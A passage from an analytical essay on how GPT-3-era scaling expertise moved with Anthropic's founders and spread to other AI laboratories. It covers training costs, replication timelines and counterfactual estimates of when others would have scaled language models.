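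The scaling hypothesis, the belief that larger models with longer training will keep gaining abilities, was less exclusive by then. Amodei told Jeremy Kahn in Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) that his group held this belief more strongly than most of their colleagues, and thought there was "almost no end" to the improvement. Clark recalls that the company's early success felt inevitable to insiders because they had "done scaling laws". Both men said this after the approach had succeeded. The evidence behind their confidence was also published by May 2020, and Sutskever, who had shared the belief early, stayed at OpenAI. The founders, however, were also willing to stake a whole company on it.

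Even a few people with this experience could make a company viable. Rethink Priorities estimates that a core team needs at least two years of experience between them in training models with billions of parameters. By its estimate, a developer with about $10 million for computing could afford some failures and would need only about four people with this experience, while one with $2 million would need talent and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had in 2022. Brown, Mann and Amodei, with Kaplan, McCandlish and Henighan to plan the experiments, comfortably met the lower of these talent requirements when they started.

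### Anthropic's first two years

Amodei told prospective investors that Anthropic had the talent to build leading models at a tenth of the cost, according to Big Technology. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google and an early investor, said there was "essentially no data" at that stage, so he based his decision on the people. He expected "a very interesting research lab". Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021 and $580 million in April 2022. About $500 million of the 2022 funding came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, received non-voting shares.

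It was plausible to build a model like GPT-3 for a tenth of what GPT-3 cost. Skipping all the trial and error would have cut the computing bill to about a quarter, and Nvidia's newer A100 chip could be up to six times as efficient as the V100s that trained GPT-3. In the best case, the two together would cut the bill by a factor of more than twenty. But rivals could buy the same chips, and no team skips every experiment. Investors were also funding a company to compete with OpenAI's future models, which would cost much more than GPT-3. By mid-2025 Amodei had raised nearly $20 billion.

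The first technical test came in December 2021, when Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They had trained a series of language models with up to 52 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. The training compute of the largest was therefore about

C ≈ 6 × (52 × 10^9) × (400 × 10^9) ≈ 1.25 × 10^23 FLOP,

or 40% of GPT-3's. That is above the 10^23 FLOP at which Rethink Priorities counts a model as similar to GPT-3. The company was small and less than a year old. Of the paper's 22 authors, at least half had come from OpenAI, including every founder except Daniela Amodei.

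The largest model kept GPT-3's ratio of width to depth, 128 to 1, but was trained on much more text for its size, with 7.7 tokens per parameter against GPT-3's 1.7. Anthropic had moved well away from its own founders' allocation rule three months before DeepMind published the correction. Anthropic may have spotted the problem independently, or may just have wanted a smaller model that was cheaper to run in later experiments.

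Anthropic's credits also show that it had to look elsewhere for people to run its computing cluster. In an April 2022 paper on training an assistant with human feedback, the company names Nicholas Joseph and McCandlish, both formerly of OpenAI, as leaders of pre-training, with help from Brown and Kaplan. Nova DasSarma and Eli Tran-Johnson, neither of whom had a credit on GPT-3, managed the cluster. One would expect this division of work from the gaps in the founders' GPT-3 credits.

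An outside comparison suggests that the result was good as well as quick. In November 2022 Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University published *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, which tested 30 models on the same tasks. A 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic came third for accuracy, behind OpenAI's best model and one from Microsoft and Nvidia that was ten times its size. Anthropic and OpenAI had both trained their models to follow instructions, and the Stanford team thought this explained much of those models' advantage. If so, the founders' experience with human feedback may have mattered as much as their experience with scale.

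Anthropic says it finished training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022. It tested that version privately and released Claude in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT.

This supports the claim that the founders brought useful expertise, but it can't show how much of Anthropic's speed was due to them. Anthropic also had newer chips, better public software and a lot of money. AI21 Labs, whose founders did not come from OpenAI, announced its 178-billion-parameter model four months before Anthropic's paper. Experience at OpenAI probably helped Anthropic move faster and avoid some expensive mistakes, without being necessary to reach GPT-3's level.

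### What OpenAI lost

The founders took their skills with them, but OpenAI lost knowledge only where nobody who stayed had it or could rebuild it. That seems most likely for scaling prediction, since all three people credited with it on GPT-3 went to Anthropic.

Codex, OpenAI's next major language model, is better evidence of what the people who left and those who stayed had started together than of what OpenAI could do alone. Mark Chen and colleagues described it in a July 2021 paper, and Amodei, Kaplan, McCandlish and Joseph are co-authors for work they did before they left. Codex was a GPT model with up to 12 billion parameters, trained further on public computer code. It solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems on the first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none. The team also found that the loss again followed a power law in model size.

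InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in a paper in March 2022, shows that the company had kept a different skill, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI's researchers used human feedback to train GPT-3 to follow instructions, and people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original with 175 billion. But the feedback training for the largest version took about 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of what GPT-3's pre-training had needed, so it is little evidence of whether OpenAI could still manage enormous runs.

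There is better evidence on choosing settings. Also in March 2022, Greg Yang of Microsoft published a method with co-authors who included Ryder and Jakub Pachocki, both of whom had stayed at OpenAI. The method changes how a network's settings depend on its width, so that the best learning rate for a small model is close to the best one for a large model. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion, which outperformed OpenAI's original GPT-3 model of that size. The search used 7% as much compute as the large run. The method gave others a procedure for making choices that had depended on experience.

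The strongest evidence is OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, from March 2023. Its researchers trained a series of small models, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c.

Here C is compute, L is loss, and a, b and c are fitted numbers, with b negative. The report takes this form of the law, including the constant c, from Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 paper. The team made its forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run, and the final loss matched it closely. OpenAI no longer employed the people who had developed the method, but their publication was enough for the team to use it.

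OpenAI also went further than Kaplan and colleagues, who could forecast a model's loss but not its abilities. It used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems, grouped by difficulty. The forecast worked well for most groups, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest. OpenAI described GPT-4 as its first large model whose training performance it could predict accurately in advance, which suggests that its forecasting was less reliable while Kaplan and McCandlish were still there.

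So the founders' departure spread OpenAI's scaling expertise to Anthropic, and OpenAI did not lack that expertise for long. It is harder to tell whether the departure caused a delay. After GPT-3, OpenAI published no larger language model until GPT-4, almost three years later, and it spent two of those years rebuilding its training software. Some of that work may have replaced know-how that had gone to Anthropic. But OpenAI still had people with GPT-3 experience, since Ryder, Christopher Hesse and Christopher Berner were all credited on GPT-3 and were among the main contributors to GPT-4's pre-training.

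A temporary setback would fit what happened in the disk drive industry. *A Good Riddance?* found that companies whose former employees founded technically sophisticated rivals did worse at first, but eventually outperformed companies that had lost nobody in this way. The study attributes the recovery partly to the shake-up itself and partly to reputation, since ambitious engineers like to join a company that produces successful founders. The gap at OpenAI also had another cause, since Microsoft first had to design and build a new supercomputer for it, and Kaplan and McCandlish could not have sped that up by staying.

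## How did GPT-3-class capability reach other laboratories?

In December 2020, the month OpenAI announced Dario Amodei's departure, DeepMind finished training a language model better than GPT-3. By August 2022 other developers had trained at least a dozen models of roughly GPT-3's class, not counting Anthropic's. Ben Cottier traced how they did it in his 2022 case studies for Rethink Priorities, which are also the source of the cost estimates for GPT-3.

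Cottier counted a model as GPT-3-class if its developer had trained it to predict the next token with at least 10^23 FLOP, about a third of what GPT-3 used. The model also had to be dense, meaning that it uses every parameter to process every token. This excludes models such as Google's Switch Transformer of January 2021, which had 1.6 trillion parameters but used only a small fraction of them for each token. Compute is an imperfect measure of ability because developers can waste it. But anyone can estimate it from a model's size and the number of tokens it was trained on, whereas test results are hard to compare because developers report different tests, often in different languages.

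He found 13 such models, including GPT-3. His nine detailed case studies cover seven of them and two others that did not qualify. He worked from papers and code repositories and consulted about 30 experts, about 17 of whom had experience with large language models. Most of the models' developers told him little, so many of his figures are estimates, and some could be several times too high or too low.

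He sorted the ways a model can spread into four mechanisms:

| Mechanism | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open publication | The developer lets others have the model itself | OPT-175B |
| Replication | Another developer trains a model of the same design from scratch and scores within two percentage points of the original | OPT-175B, in Cottier's first judgement |
| Incremental research | Another developer changes the method a little and gets a comparable or better model | Gopher, PaLM |
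| Multiple discovery | Two developers reach the same result independently | No clear case |

Cottier found nine GPT-3-class models developed between GPT-3 and May 2022, all of which came from incremental research. A laboratory that can afford to train a model of this kind has little reason to copy GPT-3 exactly, because a bigger model, or one that works in Korean or Chinese, is more useful and easier to publish.

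### Which models, and when

The last column of this table lists authors of each model's paper who had earlier worked at OpenAI.

| Model | Developer | Announced | Parameters | Former OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | Huawei and Chinese partners | April 2021 | 207 billion | None known |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver, South Korea | May 2021 | 204 billion | None known |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | AI21 Labs, Israel | August 2021 | 178 billion | None known |
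| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 530 billion | Rewon Child |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021; trained by December 2020 | 280 billion | Geoffrey Irving |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 billion | David Luan, Rewon Child |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | 175 billion | Susan Zhang |
| BLOOM | BigScience, a collaboration started by the company Hugging Face | July 2022 | 176 billion | None known |
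| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University, with the company Zhipu AI | August 2022 | 130 billion | None known |

Two of these may not belong in GPT-3's class. PanGu-α has more parameters than GPT-3, but its developers trained it with only about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, and Cottier was 90% confident that it was clearly weaker. Estimates of the compute used for HyperCLOVA differ by a factor of ten, and he gave it a 50% chance of being at least as powerful as GPT-3. His 13 models also include some from the Chinese companies Inspur and Baidu, an earlier and weaker Google model, and DeepMind's Chinchilla. He left out Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model, which passes his threshold and is the only case in which people who built GPT-3 went on to build another model of its class.

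DeepMind trained Gopher for 920 hours in November and December 2020, using almost twice GPT-3's compute. Anthropic did not exist yet, and its founders were still at OpenAI or only just leaving, so their departure cannot explain Gopher. It probably does not explain most of the other models in the table either. None of the founders went to work for any of the developers listed, and Anthropic published nothing about its own large models until December 2021, after Naver, AI21 Labs, Inspur, and Microsoft with Nvidia had announced theirs.

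Outsiders could not see how quickly DeepMind had caught up because it did not disclose Gopher for a year. Rethink Priorities estimates that the paper could have come out nine months sooner. OpenAI had also delayed publishing GPT-3, by an estimated four months. Both delays seem to have been partly meant to keep others from building such models too soon. They also made OpenAI's lead look much longer in 2021 than it was.

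### What OpenAI gave away

The GPT-3 paper saved imitators some experiments. Cottier estimates that publishing all of a model's training settings saves someone replicating it about 8% of the total computing cost (range 1% to 20%). EleutherAI, a volunteer research group that set out to reproduce GPT-3, took its settings from the paper because it could not afford to search for its own. That probably saved it between two weeks and a month.

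OpenAI kept its training software private, but other companies released software that laboratories could use instead. Nvidia released Megatron-LM, a program for splitting a transformer across many chips, in September 2019. By April 2021 its researchers had extended it to thousands of chips and published advice on configuring training runs of that size. Microsoft released a companion tool called DeepSpeed. AI21 Labs, Meta, EleutherAI and BigScience all built on Megatron-LM. Sid Black, who did most of the work on EleutherAI's largest model, found Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed frustrating to use and extend, but he was glad to have them and said Megatron-LM was very fast.

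Cottier guesses that if OpenAI had published its own code, EleutherAI would have finished two months sooner and Meta two weeks sooner. These differences are small compared with the year or more that the projects took to appear. Within a year of the GPT-3 paper, then, anyone could download a good substitute for much of the software that Brown, Mann and their colleagues had worked on. Nvidia had a motive to release such code, since it helped customers use more Nvidia chips.

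News that GPT-3 worked spread fastest, though the paper itself did little to spread it. OpenAI wrote the paper to avoid hype and skipped its usual blog post. For six weeks, Google searches for "GPT-3" stayed at 1% or 2% of the level they later reached. They shot up in mid-July 2020, when people with early access began posting demonstrations on Twitter, the most popular of which showed the model writing working code. Cottier ranks this publicity as the most important factor in speeding the spread of GPT-3-class models, ahead of donated computing and public software. He is much less sure that it changed the plans of the leading laboratories, whose researchers could judge the paper themselves.

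Early access, over which Amodei had no final say, therefore did more than his paper to make GPT-3 famous.

### Why Google and DeepMind were not first

Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, text and chips to build a model like GPT-3. According to Rethink Priorities, they lacked the insight that such models would be useful and that the gains from making them larger were predictable. They built their own after GPT-3 had shown both. OpenAI had been paying the most attention to scale, DeepMind less and Google the least, and they built models of this class in that order. DeepMind took seven months to pass GPT-3, and Google took an estimated 18 months to finish PaLM.

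Google may already have had the insight behind GPT-3. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who had worked on language models, told Cottier that laboratories like Google "clearly had the resources" before OpenAI did, but that she didn't know whether they would have made it a priority. She thought specialists found GPT-3 impressive as engineering but not especially surprising. If she is right, plenty of people at Google understood the idea but could not get it funded.

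Other accounts of Google support this. After GPT-3, Jeff Dean, then head of Google Research, reportedly urged his division to pool its computing for one giant model that would handle text and images, but Google's leaders did not take this up until ChatGPT alarmed them. David Luan, who had moved to Google from OpenAI, said on the podcast Latent Space in 2024 that Google gave its researchers computing as credits, so anyone who wanted to train a very large model had to persuade many colleagues to give up their own work. Google did train the very large model PaLM, but no researcher there could expect anything like the half of OpenAI's computing that Amodei had reportedly received for a single project.

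DeepMind seems to have been held back more by taste. *Book review*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, quotes Mallaby on how Demis Hassabis and his colleagues looked down on OpenAI's work as brute force. The reviewer thinks DeepMind underestimated scaling laws around 2019 and fell behind. DeepMind's later work on Gopher is hard to explain unless something changed its mind, such as GPT-3 or the arrival of a researcher from OpenAI.

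### People who changed employers

Cottier set aside leaks by laboratory staff and espionage because neither seemed to have mattered up to then. He also studied the spread of things such as models, code, datasets and published findings, and deliberately left out know-how that people carry in their heads. This is a serious gap, because his main finding about the leading laboratories is that they lacked an insight, and people can take an insight to a new job without copying any files. His reason for setting leaks aside is also weaker than it looks, since at least two developers at leading laboratories agreed with him in conversation that information does sometimes pass between peers.

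Geoffrey Irving is the clearest case of a researcher bringing the case for scaling from OpenAI to another laboratory. He had worked on safety at OpenAI, where he, Christiano and Amodei wrote the paper on debate, and he joined DeepMind in October 2019. Shortly afterwards he reportedly circulated a memo he had brought from OpenAI, which argued for the benefits of scaling up language models. Kaplan and McCandlish did not publish their scaling laws until three months later. Irving told Cottier that DeepMind began scaling up soon after he arrived, because he and others wanted language models for safety methods that rely on conversation. He said GPT-3 then "did add an organizational push". Irving was the last-named author of DeepMind's Gopher paper, a position that usually goes to a senior supervisor.

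OpenAI's main rival had therefore encountered the same belief that Amodei's group held, and the same safety argument for acting on it, about 15 months before Anthropic existed. It is impossible to say how much of Gopher was due to the memo and how much to GPT-3. Irving helped to lead the project he describes, but his account is easier to believe because he gives OpenAI's model some of the credit.

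Google gained people with more hands-on experience. Luan and Rewon Child, two of the GPT-2 paper's six authors, also co-wrote the PaLM paper. Child had worked on GPT-3's sparse attention, so he brought Google expertise in that area that Anthropic's founders lacked. He also co-wrote the Megatron-Turing paper. It is uncertain how much difference either man made, because the PaLM paper has more than 60 authors and Google had already invented the transformer and designed its own chips.

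Susan Zhang, first author of Meta's OPT paper, had worked on OpenAI's system for playing Dota 2. The system's training run was one of the largest of its time, though it did not involve language.

Four of the nine models in the table have a known link to former OpenAI staff, but none of those links is to an Anthropic founder. The other five have no known link, which suggests that a developer could build such a model without one. Author lists are a crude test because they do not show who gave informal advice. But AI21 Labs, which had $34.5 million in venture capital and no known recruits from OpenAI, announced a model of GPT-3's size 15 months after the GPT-3 paper.

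### Compute, then talent

The price of computing was the main obstacle for everyone except the richest companies. Across the projects that Rethink Priorities examined, total computing cost about 16 times as much as salaries. Collecting raw text like GPT-3's would have cost much less, about $660,000. Cottier was 85% confident that no university, volunteer group, very small company or state laboratory had produced a GPT-3-class model alone in the two years after GPT-3. BLOOM came closest to an exception. Most of its many contributors were volunteers, but it depended on a grant of computing worth about $3.4 million from French research agencies and on a well-funded company to organise the work.

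The next obstacle was finding people who could train models at this scale. Cottier made a simple model of how far skill can replace money:

total cost = K × Q × p × D / U

Here Q is the number of operations in the final run, and p is the price of one operation on a rented chip working at full speed. U is the fraction of full speed that the team achieves. K is all the computing in the project, including experiments and failures, divided by the computing in the final run. D is the fraction of the rental price that the developer pays, which is lower if the developer owns its chips.

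For a run the size of GPT-3's on A100 chips in 2022, Q × p is about $0.82 million. A top laboratory might have K = 2, D = 0.3 and U = 0.5, for a total cost of about $1 million. Four people with modest experience, renting chips on a one-year contract, might have K = 5, D = 0.63 and U = 0.3, for a total of about $8.6 million.

Ownership of the chips accounts for a factor of 2.1 in that difference, and the remaining factor of about 4.2 comes from K and U, which depend mostly on skill. This suggests that experienced people such as Brown and Mann could cut a new company's computing bill to about a quarter of what a less experienced team would pay, which is perhaps the best available estimate of their value to it. Cottier chose round, plausible numbers as inputs, and he warned that the actual relation between experience and efficiency is less simple. He also assumed that the less experienced team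 would eventually succeed.

EleutherAI began work on a replica of GPT-3 in December 2020, with no staff from OpenAI and no money. Google lent it chips through a free research programme, but far too few. CoreWeave, which was just starting to rent out chips, then offered its hardware for free because it wanted someone to test it and wanted to learn what customers with large models would need. EleutherAI announced the resulting model, GPT-NeoX-20B, in February 2022. It had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3, and performed clearly worse.

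The group stopped at that size because it ran out of chips. CoreWeave had a limited budget, and chips were scarce worldwide. Black estimated a 40% to 50% chance that the team had the skill to match GPT-3, given enough computing power. Cottier suspected that this was overconfident, since the team never faced the problems of a GPT-3-sized run, but he still put the chance above 20%.

Some evidence supports Black's view. EleutherAI ran its chips at 38% of their top speed, compared with a reported 21% for GPT-3. It had newer chips and Nvidia's software, and a model of 20 billion parameters is much easier to split across chips than one of 175 billion. Even so, a handful of volunteers, two of whom did most of the work, had learned within about a year to train large models efficiently, largely by practising on smaller ones.

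A month later, DeepMind published the Chinchilla correction, which made it easier still to match GPT-3. Cottier calculated from DeepMind's formula that a model with only 15 billion parameters could match GPT-3's loss with a third of the compute. With the formula's fitting error corrected, the saving is closer to 40%. Either way, a developer could now aim for a smaller model, which needs less engineering as well as less compute.

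### How close was Meta's copy?

Meta's OPT-175B was the first completed attempt to replicate GPT-3, and a comparison of the two shows how much easier the job had become.

| Estimate | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All computing, including experiments | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Length of project | 92 days | 78 days |

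Better hardware and better use of it explain most of the fall in cost. An A100 chip can do up to 312 trillion operations per second, compared with 125 trillion for the V100s that trained GPT-3. Meta reported running its chips at 47% of their top speed, compared with 21% for GPT-3. Together, these two differences account for a 5.6-fold reduction, out of a total of about sevenfold. This calculation is approximate because developers do not all measure the percentage of top speed in the same way.

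Meta gave OPT-175B to approved researchers in May 2022 and published the training code. On 14 tests that both teams had reported, the model was on average about two percentage points less accurate than GPT-3. This narrowly met Cottier's definition of a replication, so his headline figure for how long an openly available equivalent took is 23 months.

Cottier later changed his mind about OPT. People who had used both models complained that OPT was much worse in practice, and in January 2023 he added a note that it was very likely significantly less capable than GPT-3 overall. He said that if he were starting again, he would probably not count it as a successful replication. Some of the complaints may have been unfair, because by 2022 OpenAI's customers were using improved versions of GPT-3 rather than the 2020 model. But Cottier's revision still undermines the 23-month figure. As late as November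 2022, he was 90% confident that nobody could freely download a model that was uncontroversially better than GPT-3.

A better date for when an openly available model matched GPT-3 is February 2023, when Meta announced LLaMA. The 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most of the tests Meta reported. Meta meant to give the models only to approved researchers, but somebody posted them online within about a week, so a leak did help spread this level of capability. By this dating, a rich rival took seven months to match GPT-3, and the general public got a comparable model after 33 months.

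Meta's struggle is also the best evidence here that tacit knowledge mattered. Meta had the GPT-3 paper, good software, newer chips and plenty of money, yet its first attempt was worse than GPT-3, which was two years older. Anthropic's much smaller model beat Meta's OPT in Stanford's 2022 comparison. Training to follow instructions gave Anthropic's model an advantage, but the founders' experience may well explain some of the gap.

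### How long a lead lasts now

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that followers catch up faster than they did with GPT-3. Cottier later joined Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, and led a November 2024 study there which found that the best downloadable models had trailed the best private ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. In October 2025 Epoch AI combined many tests into one index and put the average gap since 2023 at about three months. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months over the same period. Many of the strongest downloadable models were Chinese by then, so the two averages are somewhat hard to reconcile and are best read as a range.

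New methods can spread as quickly as models. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It kept the method secret but published graphs showing that accuracy rose with more training and more time to think. As with GPT-3, rivals could see from the graphs alone that the approach was worth a great deal of computing. Four months after the preview, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on several tests of mathematics and programming, and published both the model and an account of its training. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. That accusation comes from a competitor, but it describes a way of acquiring capability that hardly existed in 2020.

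Both kinds of comparison probably make followers look closer than they are. OPT matched GPT-3 on tests but disappointed its users, and developers today have even more reason to tune models for well-known tests. The comparisons also count a model only from its public release. DeepMind had Gopher for a year before outsiders could compare it with other models, and no index can measure the lead of a laboratory that keeps its best model private today.

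## Would others have scaled language models as soon without them?

Most of the laboratories that built GPT-3-class models after OpenAI knew when they started that GPT-3 had worked. It is harder to judge what they would have done without that knowledge. There is strong evidence that others would soon have found the scaling laws, fairly good evidence that they would soon have built a model like GPT-3, and weak evidence that they would soon have spent the billions of dollars that the industry later put into scaling.

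### The scaling laws

Researchers noticed smooth improvement with scale long before OpenAI existed. In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft trained programs on up to a billion words of text to choose between easily confused words, and the programs' error seems to have fallen as a power law.

Dario Amodei first saw the pattern at Baidu. Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Speech 2*, described a system that turned recorded English or Mandarin speech into text. They trained one network design, with 68 million parameters, on random samples of their English recordings:

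| Hours of speech | Word error rate, ordinary recordings | Word error rate, noisy recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.2% | 51.0% |
| 1,200 | 13.8% | 23.0% |
| 2,400 | 11.7% | 20.4% |
| 6,000 | 9.5% | 15.9% |
| 12,000 | 8.5% | 13.6% |

The team concluded that the error followed a power law and fell by about 40% with every tenfold increase in data. The fit is loose, since the first tenfold increase cut the error on ordinary recordings by 53% and the second by 39%. In a separate test, they enlarged one type of network from 18 million to 100 million parameters and the error fell from 10.6% to 7.8%, but they gave no formula for the effect of size.

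Amodei told Big Technology that this work had a big impact on him because he "saw these very smooth trends". The paper lists its 34 authors alphabetically, so his name coming first doesn't indicate his share of the work. Greg Diamos, a co-author who had encouraged Baidu to hire Amodei, calls predictable improvement with scale the most significant discovery he has seen in his life.

Diamos and others at Baidu carried on after Amodei left. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) used about 50 years of GPU time to test the pattern in four fields. They took samples from each dataset, roughly doubling the size each time, and searched for the model size that did best on each sample. In every field, the error of these best models fell as a power law as the samples grew, though at very different rates.

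| Task | Exponent for data | Effect of doubling the data |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | error about 4% lower |
| Translating German into English | 0.128 | error about 8% lower |
| Recognizing speech | 0.299 | error about 19% lower |
| Classifying images | 0.309 | error about 19% lower |

Two quite different network designs had almost exactly the same exponent on word prediction. A better design lowered the whole curve but did not make it steeper. Hestness and colleagues pointed out that such curves could help a laboratory project how much computing it would need to reach a given accuracy. OpenAI did something close to this when it planned GPT-3. But the language models that Hestness's team tested used designs older than the transformer, and the team trained the word-level ones on at most 40% of a billion-word dataset.

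A university group came closer still to OpenAI's result. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, varied model size and data together on six image datasets and three text datasets. They found that the error roughly followed

error ≈ a / n^α + b / m^β + c

Here n is the amount of data, m is the number of parameters, and c is the error that would remain with unlimited data and parameters. The researchers added a correction for models so small, or trained on so little data, that they did no better than chance. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla formula has the same form as this one.

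The group then checked whether small experiments could predict the results of larger ones. They fitted the formula to models with at most a sixteenth of the full parameter count and an eighth of the data. Its predictions for the larger models were typically within 5% of the measured error, on a standard image dataset and on 100 million words of Wikipedia. The largest language model in the study had only 41 million parameters.

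This paper appeared in September 2019, four months before OpenAI's. Kaplan and colleagues say they had finished their own work before this closely related paper came out. So two groups, apparently working independently, found how loss depends jointly on model size and the amount of data within months of each other.

The largest model in OpenAI's study had 37 times as many parameters as the university group's largest language model, and the study's dataset had about 160 times as many words as the group's largest text dataset. The study also included compute in its formulas, which the two earlier studies had not done. A laboratory could use Kaplan and colleagues' results to estimate the loss it would reach with a given amount of compute and how to divide that compute between model size and data, although their advice on the division turned out to be wrong.

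In the Baidu team's earlier language experiments, the best model size grew more slowly than the dataset. Kaplan and colleagues found nearly the opposite, that the dataset could grow more slowly than the model. DeepMind later concluded that the two should grow at the same rate, which lies between the earlier findings. Baidu doesn't deserve credit for anticipating DeepMind's result, though, because its researchers looked for the best model for a given dataset, not the best use of a fixed amount of compute.

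Someone else would probably have measured scaling laws for large transformers within about a year. The method was public, and the main thing missing was a group with enough chips and the interest to apply it.

Baidu published its scaling curves in 2017, but no company responded by training a giant language model. The language results could even be read as discouraging, because language had the smallest exponent of the four fields. Hestness and colleagues took this to mean that language models would need much more data to improve significantly. Amodei's group saw a similarly shallow curve about two years later and concluded that OpenAI should pay for a much larger model.

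### A model like GPT-3

Other companies were already making language models much larger before GPT-3 appeared.

| Model | Developer | Announced | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 billion |
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | August 2019 | 8.3 billion |
| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 11 billion |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion |

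The record parameter count for language models grew elevenfold in the year between GPT-2 and Turing-NLG, doubling about every three and a half months. At that rate, it would have reached GPT-3's 175 billion around January 2021, eight months after the GPT-3 paper.

This projection rests on only four models, and OpenAI's own work influenced the trend, since Nvidia based its model closely on GPT-2. It was also far from obvious that the trend would continue. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that scale might be most of what intelligence requires, but even he had thought, after seeing the results from Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, that the gains from scaling were starting to diminish. He had expected further scaling to be hard to justify by about 100 billion parameters.

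Parameter counts also understate how much compute Google was already using for language models. In January 2020 it announced Meena, a chatbot with only 2.6 billion parameters. Epoch, a research group, puts Meena's training compute at about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which is more than a third of GPT-3's and just above Ben Cottier's threshold for a GPT-3-class model. Google had used that compute to train a small model on the same collection of online conversations many times over. It could have trained a far larger model with the same chips.

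Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, worked on Google's chatbot Meena and wanted the company to go much further. He reportedly circulated a memo called "Meena Eats the World", in which he predicted that language models would come to use most of the world's computing power. Google declined to release Meena to the public, and Shazeer left in 2021 to start his own company. So Google had the chips and at least one eminent researcher who believed in scale as firmly as Amodei did, but Shazeer could not persuade the company to act on that belief.

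David Luan blamed Google's system of computing credits for the company falling behind OpenAI. That fits Shazeer's experience, but it can't be the full explanation, because Google did provide the computing power for Meena and T5. Luan may also have favored his own former team at OpenAI when explaining why it got ahead.

Branwen thought OpenAI differed from its rivals mainly in its belief in scaling. A few months after GPT-3 came out, he wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that Google and DeepMind had the hardware, the budgets and the people, but "they lack a vision". He thought that Google's researchers were too practical to gamble on something so speculative, and that DeepMind expected to build intelligence out of separately invented parts, much as the brain has specialized regions, and would scale up a part only once it had found the right algorithm. OpenAI had less money than either and was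 betting on an idea its rivals looked down on. Branwen challenged his readers to name a single dense model since GPT-3 that was even as large as Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter model.

DeepMind was only months away from training Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, though nobody outside DeepMind could have known it. Branwen later acknowledged that both laboratories moved a long way towards scaling after May 2020, and that DeepMind did so fairly quickly. He had been wrong about how firmly DeepMind held its view. His argument can still explain why DeepMind wasn't first, because GPT-3 gave DeepMind's leaders a reason to change their minds.

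People at OpenAI seem to have believed that rivals were close behind. One employee told the researcher Toby Shevlane that delaying the GPT-3 paper had been a strain because another laboratory might have published first. No rival announced a dense model as large as GPT-3 until the spring of 2021.

### Cottier's estimate of six months

In his case studies for Rethink Priorities, Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had not published the GPT-3 and scaling-law papers, another developer would have needed about six months to arrive at the laws or a comparable model. His 90% range was 1 to 18 months.

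He began by asking when people should have expected a model with GPT-3's training compute, judging by what they knew just before it appeared. He combined three answers:

| Method | Expected arrival after the GPT-3 paper | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of five trends in training compute | 25 months | 30% |
| The trend for language models, allowing for one that used ten times more compute than the trend | 2 months | 50% |
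| The view of a researcher who had trained large language models | 12 months | 20% |

The combined estimate was

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months.

Cottier then cut this to six months, partly because of Iulia Turc's view that GPT-3 had not surprised specialists much. He also thought the compute trends did not fully reflect the growth of interest in language models since 2018. He widened the range because he knew almost nothing about what DeepMind and Google had been planning.

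The inputs are unreliable. The five trends gave dates ranging from February 2021 to October 2026, and the two-month answer, which has half the weight, came from reading a chart by eye.

The result is also hard to reconcile with the timing of Gopher, which DeepMind finished seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Cottier used the same six months as his estimate of how much GPT-3 had sped up DeepMind and Google. If that estimate is right, Gopher would otherwise have been ready about 13 months after the paper, and no equivalent of GPT-3 would have existed until then unless another company had been quicker.

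About a year is therefore a better central guess than six months. It is well within Cottier's range, matches the opinion of the researcher he consulted, and is only a few months longer than the trend in parameter counts suggests.

Cottier imagined a world in which OpenAI trained GPT-3 and kept quiet about it, not one in which Amodei's group had never worked there. Without the group, DeepMind might have started later, since Geoffrey Irving would have brought less evidence for scaling with him from OpenAI. But the people most likely to build GPT-3 without Amodei were his own colleagues. Sutskever and Altman had backed his plan, and some of its opponents only wanted to take smaller steps.

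Without Anthropic's future founders, OpenAI would probably have trained a model of ten or twenty billion parameters in 2020 and something like GPT-3 a year or so later. This is a guess, but the evidence from DeepMind suggests about the same delay.

### Billions of dollars

Developers who followed GPT-3 each needed roughly $1 million to $10 million of computing. A large technology company can spend that on an experiment without changing its strategy. But there is much less evidence that anyone besides OpenAI and its backers was about to commit billions.

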